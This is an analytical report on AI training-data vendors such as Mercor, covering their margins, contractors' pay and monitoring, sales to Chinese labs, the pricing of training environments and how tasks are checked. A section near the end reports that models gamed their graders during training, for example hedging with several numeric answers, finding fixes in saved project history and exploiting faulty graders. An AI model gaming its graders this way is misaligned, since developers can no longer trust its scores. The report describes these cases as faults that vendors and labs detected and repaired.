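Mercor's contracts with labs are also secret, but in July 2026 The Information described the company's financial documents for the first half of the year. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that article, provides further figures. Most of the evidence on working conditions comes from The Verge, which interviewed more than 30 workers in the data supply chain, most of whom used false names because they feared reprisals.

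### From interview to invoice

An applicant creates a profile, picks a job listing and talks to an AI interviewer on video for about 20 minutes. The software asks questions based on the applicant's CV and follows up on the answers. According to Kim, applicants can retake the interview up to three times, and some roles also require a written exercise. Mercor counts a pass toward similar roles, so a physician who has passed a test of diagnostic reasoning needn't retake it for the next project.

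Automated interviews let a small staff recruit a large pool of experts. Mercor had conducted more than 100,000 interviews by February 2025. At 20 minutes each, they would have taken about 17 human interviewers a year of full-time work, and Mercor had only 30 full-time American employees when its annualised revenue reached $50 million. The interview can show that an expert can discuss their field sensibly, but not whether they will stay careful through hours of writing a rubric.

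After identity and background checks, the expert signs a contract, installs monitoring software and joins the project's Slack channel, where managers announce tasks. The software, Insightful, records working time to the second. Mercor pays the expert for the recorded hours and charges the lab a higher rate for those hours. Other workers review finished tasks, but no public document describes what the lab checks before it pays.

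A customer that pays for remote workers by the hour needs some record of their time. Data companies also say the software helps them catch experts who use AI to do the work. But Insightful measures work partly by computer activity. If one expert, a television writer The Verge calls Chris, typed nothing for several minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working. Mercor could also deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. A lawyer may read a long contract for 15 minutes without typing, and that reading is a large part of what the lab is paying for.

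### One billed hour

Mercor paid its experts an average of $85 an hour in October 2025. 茄子 reports a gross margin of about 27% for 2025 and 33% for the second quarter of 2026, when roughly two-thirds of revenue went to contractors. The table applies both margins to the $85 hourly rate. Average pay may have changed since October 2025, so the second column is only illustrative.

| | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
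|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 27% | 33% |
| Expert receives | $85.00 | $85.00 |
| Mercor keeps | $31.44 | $41.87 |
| Lab pays | $116.44 | $126.87 |

A 27% margin equals a 37% mark-up on experts' pay, so Kim's February 2024 figure of "approximately 35%" was probably a mark-up, not a take rate. By the second quarter of 2026, the mark-up had risen to about 49%.

The reported figures don't show who paid for the increase in Mercor's margin. If experts still earned $85, labs paid about $10 more for each hour. If labs still paid $116.44, experts' pay fell to about $78. The margin could also have risen without any individual taking a pay cut if Mercor sold more finished datasets, or found lower-paid experts for work that labs bought at the old price.

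### What the $2 billion rate leaves out

Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. The $2 billion annual rate corresponds to about $167 million in June, of which about $111 million went to experts. If Mercor kept up that pace for a year at a 33% margin, it would have $660 million left after paying the experts.

Mercor still has to pay its own running costs out of that $660 million. Foody (2026) says in the company's November funding announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employees' salaries. It isn't clear whether Mercor subtracts inference costs before calculating its gross margin.

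The $2 billion rate also depends on one very good month, June. If Mercor took in $167 million that month, it took in $447 million in the previous five months, or about $89 million a month. According to 茄子, June's rate was about double that at the start of the year. These figures imply that revenue hardly grew from January to May and then jumped. A security breach in March could explain the slow spring, and a few large orders could explain the jump in June. Mercor told investors that it expected an annual rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026.

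A separate pay figure roughly supports the June rate. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Over a year this comes to about $1.5 billion, or two-thirds of $2.2 billion. The average contractor would get roughly $930 a week, or 11 hours' pay at $85 an hour. Some experts work full time, so many others must get only a few hours a week.

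### Projects that end without warning

Makers of foundation models supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue, or $559 million, in the first half of 2026. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Each customer's share of revenue isn't public, so Mercor may depend on one customer as heavily as Innodata does, or have several of similar size.

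When a lab stops a project, Mercor stops paying the experts, which is its largest cost. In the 2026 example, each hour the lab no longer buys costs Mercor $41.87 and the expert $85. Unlike Innodata, Mercor owes its workers nothing while they wait for work, so it can offer labs a great deal of flexibility, mostly at the experts' expense.

Katya, the writer who didn't know which lab her work was for, had been on her first project for two days when it was paused. A few days later, a supervisor told the several hundred people on it that it was cancelled. She had been counting on the pay to cover the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor then offered her another project on a Sunday evening. The introductory meeting was 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

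On that project, managers announced new tasks about half an hour ahead. Everyone rushed to claim them, watched a progress bar count down to zero, and then went back to asking supervisors for more hours. Another screenwriter, Mimi, heard for five weeks that a paused project was about to restart.

Pay can fall when work resumes. In late 2025 Mercor closed one project for Meta and replaced it with another that paid less. Katya's third project was almost identical to her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to write questions that the model got wrong, with no extra time.

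The Verge doesn't say whether the lab or Mercor saved the $8. In the second-quarter example, Mercor's margin on the hour would rise from 33% to 39% if the lab's price stayed the same, but Mercor would gain nothing if the lab got a discount of $8 or more. Nearly all the workers The Verge interviewed said that as projects went on, demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell.

Mercor can do this because plenty of professionals need the work. In August 2025 the job platform Handshake reported that its listings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26%. Paying less may not harm the data if equally good people accept the lower rate. But Mercor also replaced people who couldn't meet its new demands, and a new recruit doesn't know things that an expert with the same degree has learned from three weeks of working to a lab's standards.

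### Shorter limits and unpaid hours

Mercor mostly bills by the hour, as Sama did, and its experts also describe constant pressure to work faster. One retail specialist had to write requests for inventory dashboards that a model would fail to build correctly. Her time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half.

At the rates in the second-quarter example, the shorter limit would cut the lab's bill for a task from $1,015 to $444 and Mercor's share from $335 to $147. Mercor would therefore have little reason to shorten the limit unless the customer wanted cheaper tasks or had capped the total hours, as OpenAI may have done at Sama. If Mercor had instead agreed a fixed price for each task, it would keep all the money it saved on pay. The Verge's interviews don't show which arrangement applied, though Mercor's contracts might.

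Chris started switching Insightful off while he read instructions, to appear faster. If he ran over a limit, he stopped the timer and finished the task unpaid. He had noticed that people who mentioned on Slack that they had run over were sometimes gone the next day.

This unpaid work misleads managers about how long good work takes. If a task takes five hours and the expert records three and a half, the limit looks reasonable in Mercor's records. At $85 an hour, the expert earns $297.50, or $59.50 for each hour actually worked. A manager who sees everyone meeting the limit may shorten it again. If the lab uses these records to plan its next order, it will also underestimate the cost of careful work.

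The retail specialist also switched off Insightful, Mercor's monitoring software, but she used the time to ask ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her requests harder. She then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Mercor bans using chatbots this way, but Insightful couldn't record it while switched off.

A lab may have trouble catching this because it asked for requests that its model fails on, and these may well qualify. A request can be hard because it reflects a real problem in running a shop, or because a chatbot has added conditions that no shopkeeper would ask for. Only the first kind is worth an expert's rate, and someone who knows retail would have to tell them apart.

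In October 2025, workers sued Mercor and OpenAI in California. Kim reports that the workers make much the same claims about contractor status, overtime and breaks as the lawsuit against Surge, and also object to intrusive monitoring software on their own computers. If employment taxes and benefits added 15% to an $85 wage, they would cost $12.75 an hour, or 30% of Mercor's share in the second-quarter example. Mercor could try to pass this cost on to labs, but the labs might buy fewer hours.

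### The March 2026 breach

In March 2026 Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, in which attackers reach a company through another company's software or services. 虎嗅网 reports that four terabytes of data leaked and that Mercor faced class actions. A company in Mercor's position holds its experts' personal records as well as labs' plans.

Meta paused its work with Mercor because of the breach, according to a Wired report cited by 茄子. The work had not resumed by July, and in November 虎嗅网 still described it as paused. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) says that the breach "cost it Meta", which suggests a permanent loss, but the pause may not have been final. It isn't clear how much Meta had been spending.

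Meta could wait because it had other vendors, including Scale. Mercor seems to have survived the pause well, since its revenue in June was about twice its revenue in January. Growing demand from other labs can hide the loss of a large customer, at least for a while.

In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee had downloaded confidential documents about customer strategy before joining Mercor. Labs that moved their work from Scale to Mercor after Meta's investment in Scale wanted to protect their plans, but the lawsuit suggests that changing vendors might not be enough, because employees can take confidential documents to a competitor.

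### Sales to Chinese labs

American vendors also sell training data to Chinese labs. Forbes investigated these sales in August 2026, and *The $500M Side Door*, from the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, describes Forbes's findings in detail. Sales teams from large American vendors went to a machine-learning conference in Seoul expecting to meet their usual American customers, and found Chinese labs there with lists of data they wanted. Tencent's list included finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves.

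Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend roughly $500 million a year with American data vendors. The figure comes from two entrepreneurs in the data business, who based it on estimates of the market's size by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It could easily be far off. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* adds that the estimate covers more than reinforcement-learning environments, for which there is no separate figure. If the estimate is about right, these labs' spending would be roughly 5% of the $10 billion that investors and insiders thought labs spent on data in 2025.

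*Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, a New York Post article (King, 2026), lists four vendors that reportedly sell to Chinese labs, including Turing and AfterQuery, an American data company.

| Vendor | Reported business with Chinese labs | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About 2% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | Declined to comment to Forbes, but later confirmed that it had Chinese customers |
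| AfterQuery | At least $50 million in recurring revenue | Does not disclose its customers |
| Surge AI | Edwin Chen travelled to China to meet lab executives | Does not disclose its customers |
| Turing | No figure reported | Did not reply to the New York Post |

In December 2026, Mercor's chief executive said that Chinese customers supplied less than 1% of its revenue, according to RB.RU's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026), a Russian summary of another Forbes report. This is compatible with the earlier 2%, because the share would fall below 1% if total revenue more than doubled while Chinese sales stayed the same. Mercor still seems to want more Chinese customers. Two people familiar with its plans told The Information that it would open an office in Asia in 2027 and look for customers there, including Chinese model developers (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand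 for AI Training Data Grows*).

Vendors can legally sell rubrics and training tasks to Chinese labs, because current US export rules restrict advanced chips but not training data of this kind. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, wants vendors to choose between Chinese labs and US government contracts. The choice would be easy for Mercor, which gets very little of its revenue from China and told staff in July that it had won a federal contract, but it could be much harder for AfterQuery.

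Scale turned down a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national-security grounds, but its competitors kept selling to Chinese customers. The data consultant Sean Cai told Forbes that banning these exports would harm American open-source developers, because only the two or three richest labs could afford to build their own networks of experts. Presumably smaller developers would suffer if the loss of Chinese revenue led vendors to raise prices or stop making datasets that several customers can share.

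### What American labs might be paying for

Founders of Micro1 and Scale publicly criticised Mercor's sales to Chinese labs. Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation that the company was helping those labs copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics have a commercial interest in frightening Mercor's customers, but those customers have reason to ask what Mercor is providing to the Chinese labs.

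A vendor that sold a Chinese lab the rubrics OpenAI had ordered would be handing over OpenAI's work and quite possibly breaking its contract. But a vendor can also use what it learned on OpenAI's order to write new rubrics for general sale. Roko's Basilisk describes both practices. It calls the standard package "built for one lab and then resold" in one passage, and says in another that vendors reuse the methods they developed on custom projects. There is no public evidence that Mercor sold a lab's own files to a Chinese customer.

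Reusing know-how in this way is much harder to prevent than reselling files, even if every expert keeps the lab's secrets. In effect, the first customer pays for a lot of trial and error that later customers avoid.

A resold dataset can also be much more profitable than a custom one. Suppose a vendor pays experts $1 million to build a dataset. It could sell the data to one lab for $1.49 million and keep 33% of the revenue, or sell copies to four labs for $600,000 each and keep 58%.

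| | One exclusive customer | Four customers |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer pays | $1.49 million | $600,000 |
| Vendor's revenue | $1.49 million | $2.4 million |
| Paid to experts | $1 million | $1 million |
| Vendor keeps | $0.49 million | $1.4 million |

Each of the four pays 60% less than the exclusive customer, so an American lab may well prefer the shared dataset for ordinary skills such as reading invoices. To keep the data from competitors, it would have to pay about $2.4 million, which would make exclusivity as profitable for the vendor as sharing. It would also need a contract that forbids resale and reuse of its rubrics, and some way to check that the vendor complies. A list of the vendor's other customers would help, but vendors rarely provide one.

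American labs probably care when a vendor also sells to another buyer, whether that buyer is Chinese or American. The national-security argument is that sales to China also harm the public, which the vendor and its customers have little reason to consider. *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covers an October report warning that the sales put national security and America's technological lead at risk. Chinese regulators have reportedly discussed limits on training data leaving China.

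### Customers beyond the labs

On November 10, 2026, Mercor announced it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. The round let employees sell some of their shares, so not all of the $750 million went to the company. The valuation is ten times the $2 billion annual rate and about 30 times the $660 million Mercor would keep after paying experts.

Foody's announcement focuses on businesses that want their own AI agents. These businesses would start with an open model, have Mercor's experts test it on their real work, and train it further where it fails. In an accounts department, the experts might check whether an agent follows the company's rules for approving an unusual invoice. Mercor's investor material lists the financial companies Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers, according to 茄子.

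Mercor forecasts that AI start-ups and large companies will supply more of its revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share will fall below a third by 2030. This is very ambitious. At June's annual rate, model makers were spending about $1.82 billion with Mercor and other customers about $180 million. Even if model makers' spending stayed flat, other customers would have to spend more than $3.64 billion a year by 2030, 20 times as much as in 2026, which would mean roughly doubling their spending every year.

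Growth in lab revenue would make the target harder to reach, while a sudden loss of lab work would make it easier, so the share alone isn't a good measure of success. Mercor would be better protected if it had enough other work to cover its own costs after losing its largest lab customer.

Some of the new customers may also cut their data budgets at the same time as the frontier labs, for instance if models became good enough to write their own training tasks. Nvidia, which uses Mercor's data for its open-source models according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*, could be one of them. Nvidia also invested in Mercor's November round, but the whole round amounts to less than 4% of Mercor's valuation, so the investment gives labs much less reason to worry than Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale did.

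Businesses also have secrets to protect. Foody says of Mercor's work for labs and businesses, "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." This is a good argument to investors, but a bank that lets Mercor study how its analysts work might reasonably ask whether a lab will later pay for what Mercor learned.

### Where a higher margin could come from

Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If it earned all its revenue from hourly work, it would have to charge labs more or pay experts less to reach those margins. The table starts from the second-quarter example, in which the lab pays $126.87 and the expert gets $85.

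| Gross margin | Lab's price if the expert still gets $85 | Expert's pay if the lab still pays $126.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | $126.87 | $85.00 |
| 46% | $157.41 | $68.51 |
| 56% | $193.18 | $55.82 |

Labs would probably resist a 24% price rise by 2027, and a 52% rise by 2030 even more. Palazzolo argues in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that data start-ups seem to have no lasting advantage over one another, and reports that Anthropic has tried many of them. Kim argues the opposite, that Mercor's service gets harder to replace because its software learns from each project which experts suit a particular lab. Both could be partly right. Better matching is worth paying for, but a lab that already uses several vendors can easily find out how much it is worth.

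Experts have less power to resist, as Katya's $8 cut shows. But the best specialists can earn good money elsewhere, and a 34% pay cut would drive away the people labs hire Mercor to find. Mercor could more safely cut pay for writers and other professionals who have few alternatives. Its margin would then depend partly on how weak the job market is, and a recovery could raise its costs.

New products could raise the margin without changing anyone's hourly rate. Mercor already advertises off-the-shelf data on its website, and in July it bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for training agents. If hourly work kept its 33% margin and these products had an 80% margin, they would have to supply about 28% of revenue to raise the overall margin to 46%, or 49% to raise it to 56%. The 80% is a guess, and the margin on a simulated workplace that needs constant repairs could be much lower.

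Mercor expects foundation-model makers to remain its largest source of revenue until 2028, so it can't rely mainly on sales to other businesses to lift its margin from 33% to 46% in 2027. It would have to sell labs many more products that don't need an expert's time for every sale, or keep a larger share of what it already bills for experts' hours. Shared datasets are an obvious candidate for such products, but they earn the most when several competing labs buy the same one.

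## Training environments: paying for tasks that a model can learn from

Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake all sell training environments and compete with dozens of small specialist firms. Their contracts are secret. Most of the public evidence on prices comes from Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at labs and vendors in early 2026 for the research group Epoch AI and quoted them anonymously. The most detailed account of a buyer's tests comes from Reflection AI, a Mercor customer that published a report on how it trained its model Beam. Much of the other evidence comes from vendors' descriptions of their own products.

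### One task in an investment bank

Mercor sells office tasks for training and has published 480 similar ones as a benchmark, which *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes. In one task, an AI agent must give the price-earnings ratio of the company with the stock ticker KVUE to two decimal places.

The agent starts with the files of an imaginary project. Professionals created them by spending five to ten days playing partners, analysts and customers, and making the emails, spreadsheets and slides. An investment-banking project has 172 files on average. The agent can open these files with simulated mail, chat, calendar and spreadsheet programs, but can't search the web.

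The agent's instruction is to divide the share price from a valuation model by the diluted earnings per share from the annual accounts. If these are $21.50 and $0.86, the ratio is 25.00. An agent that mistakenly uses basic earnings per share of $0.87 gets 24.71.

An expert writes the correct answer and a rubric for each task, and a second AI model checks the agent's reply against each criterion. The agent passes only if its reply meets every criterion. On 747 judgements that experts had also made, the grading model got 11 wrong, or about 1.5%. But a task has about four criteria on average, so the grader would make at least one mistake on roughly 6% of tasks if its errors were independent.

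During training, the lab has the model attempt the same task many times, scores each attempt and adjusts the model to favour the behaviour seen in successful ones. The lab can also give partial credit for each criterion met, which helps when the model rarely meets them all.

### Prices and budgets

The first price in the table comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The others come from Barber and Denain's interviews.

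| What the lab buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Good replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000 |
| One exceptionally complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A contract | $300,000 to $500,000 in some cases, often over $1 million a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

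Website replicas are a small expense for a frontier lab. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop its ChatGPT Agent, and 300 would have cost about $6 million. A lab can reuse a replica for later models. Tasks cost more in total because a lab needs so many of them, and they become too easy as the model improves.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report doesn't show what Anthropic actually spent. At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. That sum is about a tenth of what insiders thought all labs together spent on data in 2025. Labs spend much more on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

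The labs buy in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. They think it wants many competing suppliers so that prices fall, and they expect investors in those suppliers to bear some of the cost. OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams drive the purchases.

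Most of the specialist firms have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. A firm this small probably depends on its largest customer at least as much as Innodata does, and has much less money to survive if that customer leaves.

### Mechanize and Deeptune

Mechanize is one of these specialists and concentrates on software engineering. Its founders argued in August 2025 that labs should buy fewer and better tasks (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*). They assumed that each attempt would soon produce 500,000 tokens, the word fragments a model writes, at a price of $15 per million. With 64 attempts in each training run and five runs, the computing for one task costs

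$$0.5 \times \$15 \times 64 \times 5 = \$2{,}400$$

A lab that spends $2,400 on computing would be foolish to save a few hundred dollars by buying a bad task. Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, and that full-time specialists would replace large numbers of cheap contractors.

The argument is sound, but the $2,400 is what a lab could charge customers for that computing, including its profit. Reflection's costs appear to have been far lower. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or some 7 million chip-hours, to train on nearly a million tasks. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, that comes to about $35 per task. A frontier lab with a larger model and longer tasks would spend more, but for a buyer like Reflection, a $2,000 task could cost many times as much as the computing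 used to train on it. Reflection describes vendors' tasks as high in quality and difficulty "but expensive", and wrote software to generate many of its own.

In a conversation published by Mechanize, a speaker says that labs look for low prices on training environments because they want very large numbers of them. The speaker adds that labs will pay more for each test they use to evaluate a model, because researchers study those results themselves.

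Over two years, Deeptune recreated hundreds of business applications, from spreadsheets to the customer-management program Salesforce, as settings for office tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Deeptune had raised $43 million to build "training gyms" that simulate the work of accountants, support staff and engineers. Mercor was already a customer, and its chief executive, Foody, had personally invested in Deeptune. He said he did so mainly because Mercor might buy the company (SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026)). Mercor announced the purchase in July without disclosing the price. It had bought another environment builder in February, according to Orrick's *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026).

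Foody (2026) explains in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* that an environment needs software, tasks and graders, and that Mercor's experts already wrote the tasks and graders. Owning the software makes sense for a company with thousands of experts, because they can write many tasks for each environment. A $300,000 software replica adds $1,000 to the cost of each task if it supports 300 tasks, but only $100 if it supports 3,000. Mechanize benefits less from spreading costs this way, because a coding task often needs its own environment.

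### What a task has to pass

A model learns from a task only if some attempts score better than others, so it learns nothing from tasks it always fails or always passes. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the pass rate reaches around 70%, a lab might discard the task and move on to harder ones.

Near the lower limit, the number of attempts matters a lot to the vendor. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, it has a 27% chance (0.98^64) of failing all 64 attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all 128. If the lab pays only for accepted tasks, a vendor tested with 64 attempts goes unpaid for about a quarter of its usable tasks at this level of difficulty.

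Reflection began with several million tasks from vendors, public collections and its own software, and kept nearly one million. Its report doesn't give a separate rejection rate for vendors' tasks or state whether Reflection paid for tasks it rejected. The table shows its main checks on tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, with invented examples of the faults each check would catch in the price-earnings task. Reflection used similar checks on office tasks.

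| Check | Fault it could catch |
|---|---|
| The reference solution scores 1 in all five attempts | The grader sometimes marks 25.00 wrong |
| Doing nothing scores 0 in all five attempts | The grader passes an empty reply |
| The agent can't see privileged information | The answer is in a file the agent can open |
| A strong model succeeds at least once | The annual accounts are missing |
| An agent that tries to cheat can't get full marks | The grader accepts a list of 50 possible ratios |
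| The task isn't a near-copy of another | The same question appears with one word changed |

These checks are closer to what a lab wants than agreement between raters. Two bankers may agree that the ratio is 25.00, but their agreement doesn't show whether a model can find the right files or learn anything by trying. Running the model on the task shows the first directly and gives useful evidence of the second. It also makes disputes easier to settle than disagreements over whether an essay is shallow, because the vendor and the lab can run the same test and compare results.

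A low pass rate can still mislead, because faults in the environment can make tasks look harder than they are. When Mercor trained models on its own tasks, it found that the simulated PowerPoint program returned nothing even when a command had worked, and that some software was missing. Fixing such faults raised one model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69% before any training (Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026)).

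A grader that rejects correct answers also makes a task look hard. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in a public coding benchmark, which found that at least 59% had graders that rejected correct solutions. Such a task can pass the difficulty test if the model occasionally happens to write a solution the grader accepts, and the model then learns the grader's quirks.

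The best way to catch flawed tasks is to have a second expert solve them without seeing the answers. Mercor did this for 96 of its 480 benchmark tasks and found minor problems in 10% of those 96. The experts took an average of 1.37 hours per task, which would cost about $116 at Mercor's average pay of $85 an hour. That is more than half the price of a $200 task but less than 6% of a $2,000 one, so vendors have good reason to skip this check on cheap tasks.

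### Faults that appear during training

Some faults in tasks appear only after a model has been trained enough to exploit them. In July 2026, Mercor found that models were raising their scores on its office benchmark by giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. The rubrics checked whether a reply contained the right information, so a model could pass by offering both 24.71 and 25.00, even though a banker would need to give a client a single number.

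Mercor's experts audited the tasks three times to make sure each had a single correct answer, and the company replaced the grading model with one that gives no credit for hedging. The new grader catches far more hedged replies, but *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it marked 8.0% of correct items wrong, compared with 5.3% for a simpler grader.

Mercor's experience was not unusual. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to 114 collections of environment code during a single training run of another model, although its developers had audited the environments beforehand. In one public set of coding tasks, the model could find the correct repair in the project's saved history. Reflection also kept updating its list of cheats during training as Beam discovered new ones.

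A lab therefore needs the vendor to repair tasks long after delivery. Under terms like Appen's, which give the lab five business days to object, the lab would already have accepted most of these faults. A vendor with a quarterly contract still has a reason to fix them if it hopes for another contract.

Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. The best model passed 24.0% of Mercor's benchmark in January 2026 and 68.6% of a revised version in September. Clearer instructions account for some of the rise, but the average is now close to the level at which a lab might discard a task. Reflection's competitive programming problems became easier for its model even faster. Beam could reliably solve about 10% of them when training began and about 70% when it ended. Vendors benefit because a lab that has trained on one batch soon needs a harder one.

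### What vendors have reason to make

Once a vendor has built an environment and one task that passes, variants of that task are the cheapest thing to make next. For example, the vendor can ask for the price-earnings ratio of another company, or of the same company a year earlier. Some similarity is useful, because models learn better from tasks that share skills. But at a flat price per task, the lab pays as much for the fiftieth variant as for the first.

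Labs try to remove such copies, with mixed success. Reflection's basic filter treats two training tasks as duplicates if at least 95% of their seven-character runs match. Reflection acknowledges that this misses reworded tasks, so it also labelled command-line tasks by subject, purpose and style and compared their meanings. A vendor that knows only about the basic filter can get a copy past it by rewriting a few sentences.

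Vendors also have reason to prefer work that is easy to grade. A ratio has one correct value, but a memo is harder to grade because two good bankers can write very different ones. In Mercor's benchmark, 422 of the 480 tasks require only a message, and the other 58 require the agent to create or edit a file. Reflection removed mathematics and science questions that required a proof or an explanation, because its graders could check only short answers. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they give models more practice at finding the right number than at explaining it to a client.

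Reflection tried to correct for this in the office tasks it bought and generated, which require reports and presentations. One AI grader checked each document against the rubric, and another judged whether it achieved the purpose of the assignment. When they disagreed, the rubric was probably missing something. This is a good test of a rubric, though the second grader can miss the same problems as the first.

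Many ready-made datasets resemble the public benchmarks that labs use to advertise their models. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* offers more than 50,000 tasks, including extensions or versions of SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp, and Surge sells similar collections. Such tasks can raise a lab's score on a benchmark without containing any of its questions. They are useful if the benchmark measures useful work, but vendors can sell them even if the benchmark doesn't.

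Mercor advertises these as the same datasets that top labs use, so it treats resale as a selling point. The premium for exclusive rights helps explain which vendors resell. Suppose a task costs $500 without exclusivity and $2,000 with it. A start-up with only three customers would earn $1,500 by selling the task to all of them, so it should sell to one buyer exclusively. A vendor with six customers would earn $3,000 from non-exclusive sales and should choose those instead. This is consistent with Kourabi and Patel's finding that most of the small firms sell exclusively. Fortune (2026) reports Foody's claim that Mercor leads the market for environments and supplies every "Magnificent Seven" technology company except Tesla, which would give it plenty of buyers for a shared dataset.

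The most direct evidence that a dataset is worth buying is that training on it improves a model. Mercor trained an open model on 1,928 of its office tasks and raised the model's pass rate on the separate benchmark from 16.1% to 27.3%. At $200 to $2,000 each, those tasks would cost about $390,000 to $3.9 million. The result shows that a model can learn from the tasks, but Mercor wrote both the tasks and the benchmark. Mercor also reports gains on Terminal-Bench, an outside test, which makes the result more convincing.

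Surge AI has gone further and tied payment to such results. *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* offers labs in Surge's "Trusted Program" the chance to train on a full dataset and pay only if the model improves on the measures that matter to them. This gives Surge a reason to care about faults that no acceptance test would find. Because the data already exists, an unsuccessful trial costs Surge little. But the lab runs the evaluation and keeps any gains from training even if it decides not to pay, which is presumably why Surge limits the offer to customers it trusts.

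## What payment per label, per hour and per accepted task rewards

A lab can rarely tie a vendor's pay to how much a model improves. It usually pays for something it can count, such as labels, hours or tasks that pass a test, and hopes the vendor will also take care of everything else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows when that hope is reasonable for work in general. No published experiment seems to have varied a lab's contract with a vendor, so the evidence on payment terms comes from theory and from studies that mostly tested individual raters.

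### Paying for one duty out of two

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, teachers paid for their students' test scores may drill the tested skills and neglect writing and curiosity. Factory workers paid per item may likewise make more items of lower quality.

In a simplified version with two duties, a rater divides attention between speed, $t_1$, and care, $t_2$. The employer has a noisy measure of each. It pays a base wage $\beta$, plus $\alpha_1$ for each unit of measured speed and $\alpha_2$ for each unit of measured care. After effort and risk, the job is worth this much to the rater:

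$$\beta + \alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2 - C(t_1+t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}r(\alpha_1^2\sigma_1^2 + \alpha_2^2\sigma_2^2)$$

$C$ is the cost of effort, which depends only on the rater's total attention. The last term is the cost of unpredictable pay. It grows with $r$, the rater's dislike of risk, and with $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the noise in the two measures.

If speed and care take the same effort per minute, a rater will spend time on whichever pays more. An employer that wants both therefore has to reward them equally. But if care is hard to measure, a large reward for it makes pay depend mostly on luck. The employer then has to lower the reward for care, $\alpha_2$, and lower the reward for speed, $\alpha_1$, to match. If it can't measure care at all, any reward for speed draws attention away from care, and the best contract may be a fixed wage, provided the rater will do a decent job without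 a bonus.

The model applies to the lab and the vendor, and also to the vendor and its raters. The lab counts deliveries and perhaps errors in a sample, but it sees little of how the vendor screens raters, protects files or thinks about the instructions. Scale, for example, could leave project files open to anyone with a link and still be paid in full. The vendor counts tasks per hour and correct gold items, but it can't see how hard a rater thought about a close call. A lab that pays extra for care will get it only if the vendor also changes what it rewards raters for.

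### A dollar a label

Suppose a lab pays a vendor $1.00 a label. Careful work costs the vendor $0.80 a label and has 5% errors. Hasty work costs $0.40 and has 20%. The lab checks 10% of the labels at random and charges the vendor $F$ dollars for each error it finds. It will find an error in 0.5% of all careful labels and 2% of all hasty ones, so careful work is more profitable if

$$0.20 - 0.005F > 0.60 - 0.02F, \quad\text{or}\quad F > \frac{0.40}{0.015} \approx 26.67$$

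To make care worthwhile for the vendor, the lab has to charge it nearly 27 times the price of a label for each error the lab finds. Care costs the vendor $2.67 for each error it prevents, but the lab finds only one error in ten, so the charge has to be ten times that cost. It can't be much higher, because at $40 even a careful vendor makes no profit.

The table shows the vendor's profit on 1,000 labels under different terms.

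| Terms | Careful work | Hasty work |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | $200 | $600 |
| Lab checks 10% and doesn't pay for errors it finds | $195 | $580 |
| Lab checks every label and doesn't pay for errors | $150 | $400 |
| Lab checks 10% and charges $30 for each error | $50 | $0 |
| Lab checks 10% and rejects the whole batch if it finds more than 10 errors | $189 | –$394 |

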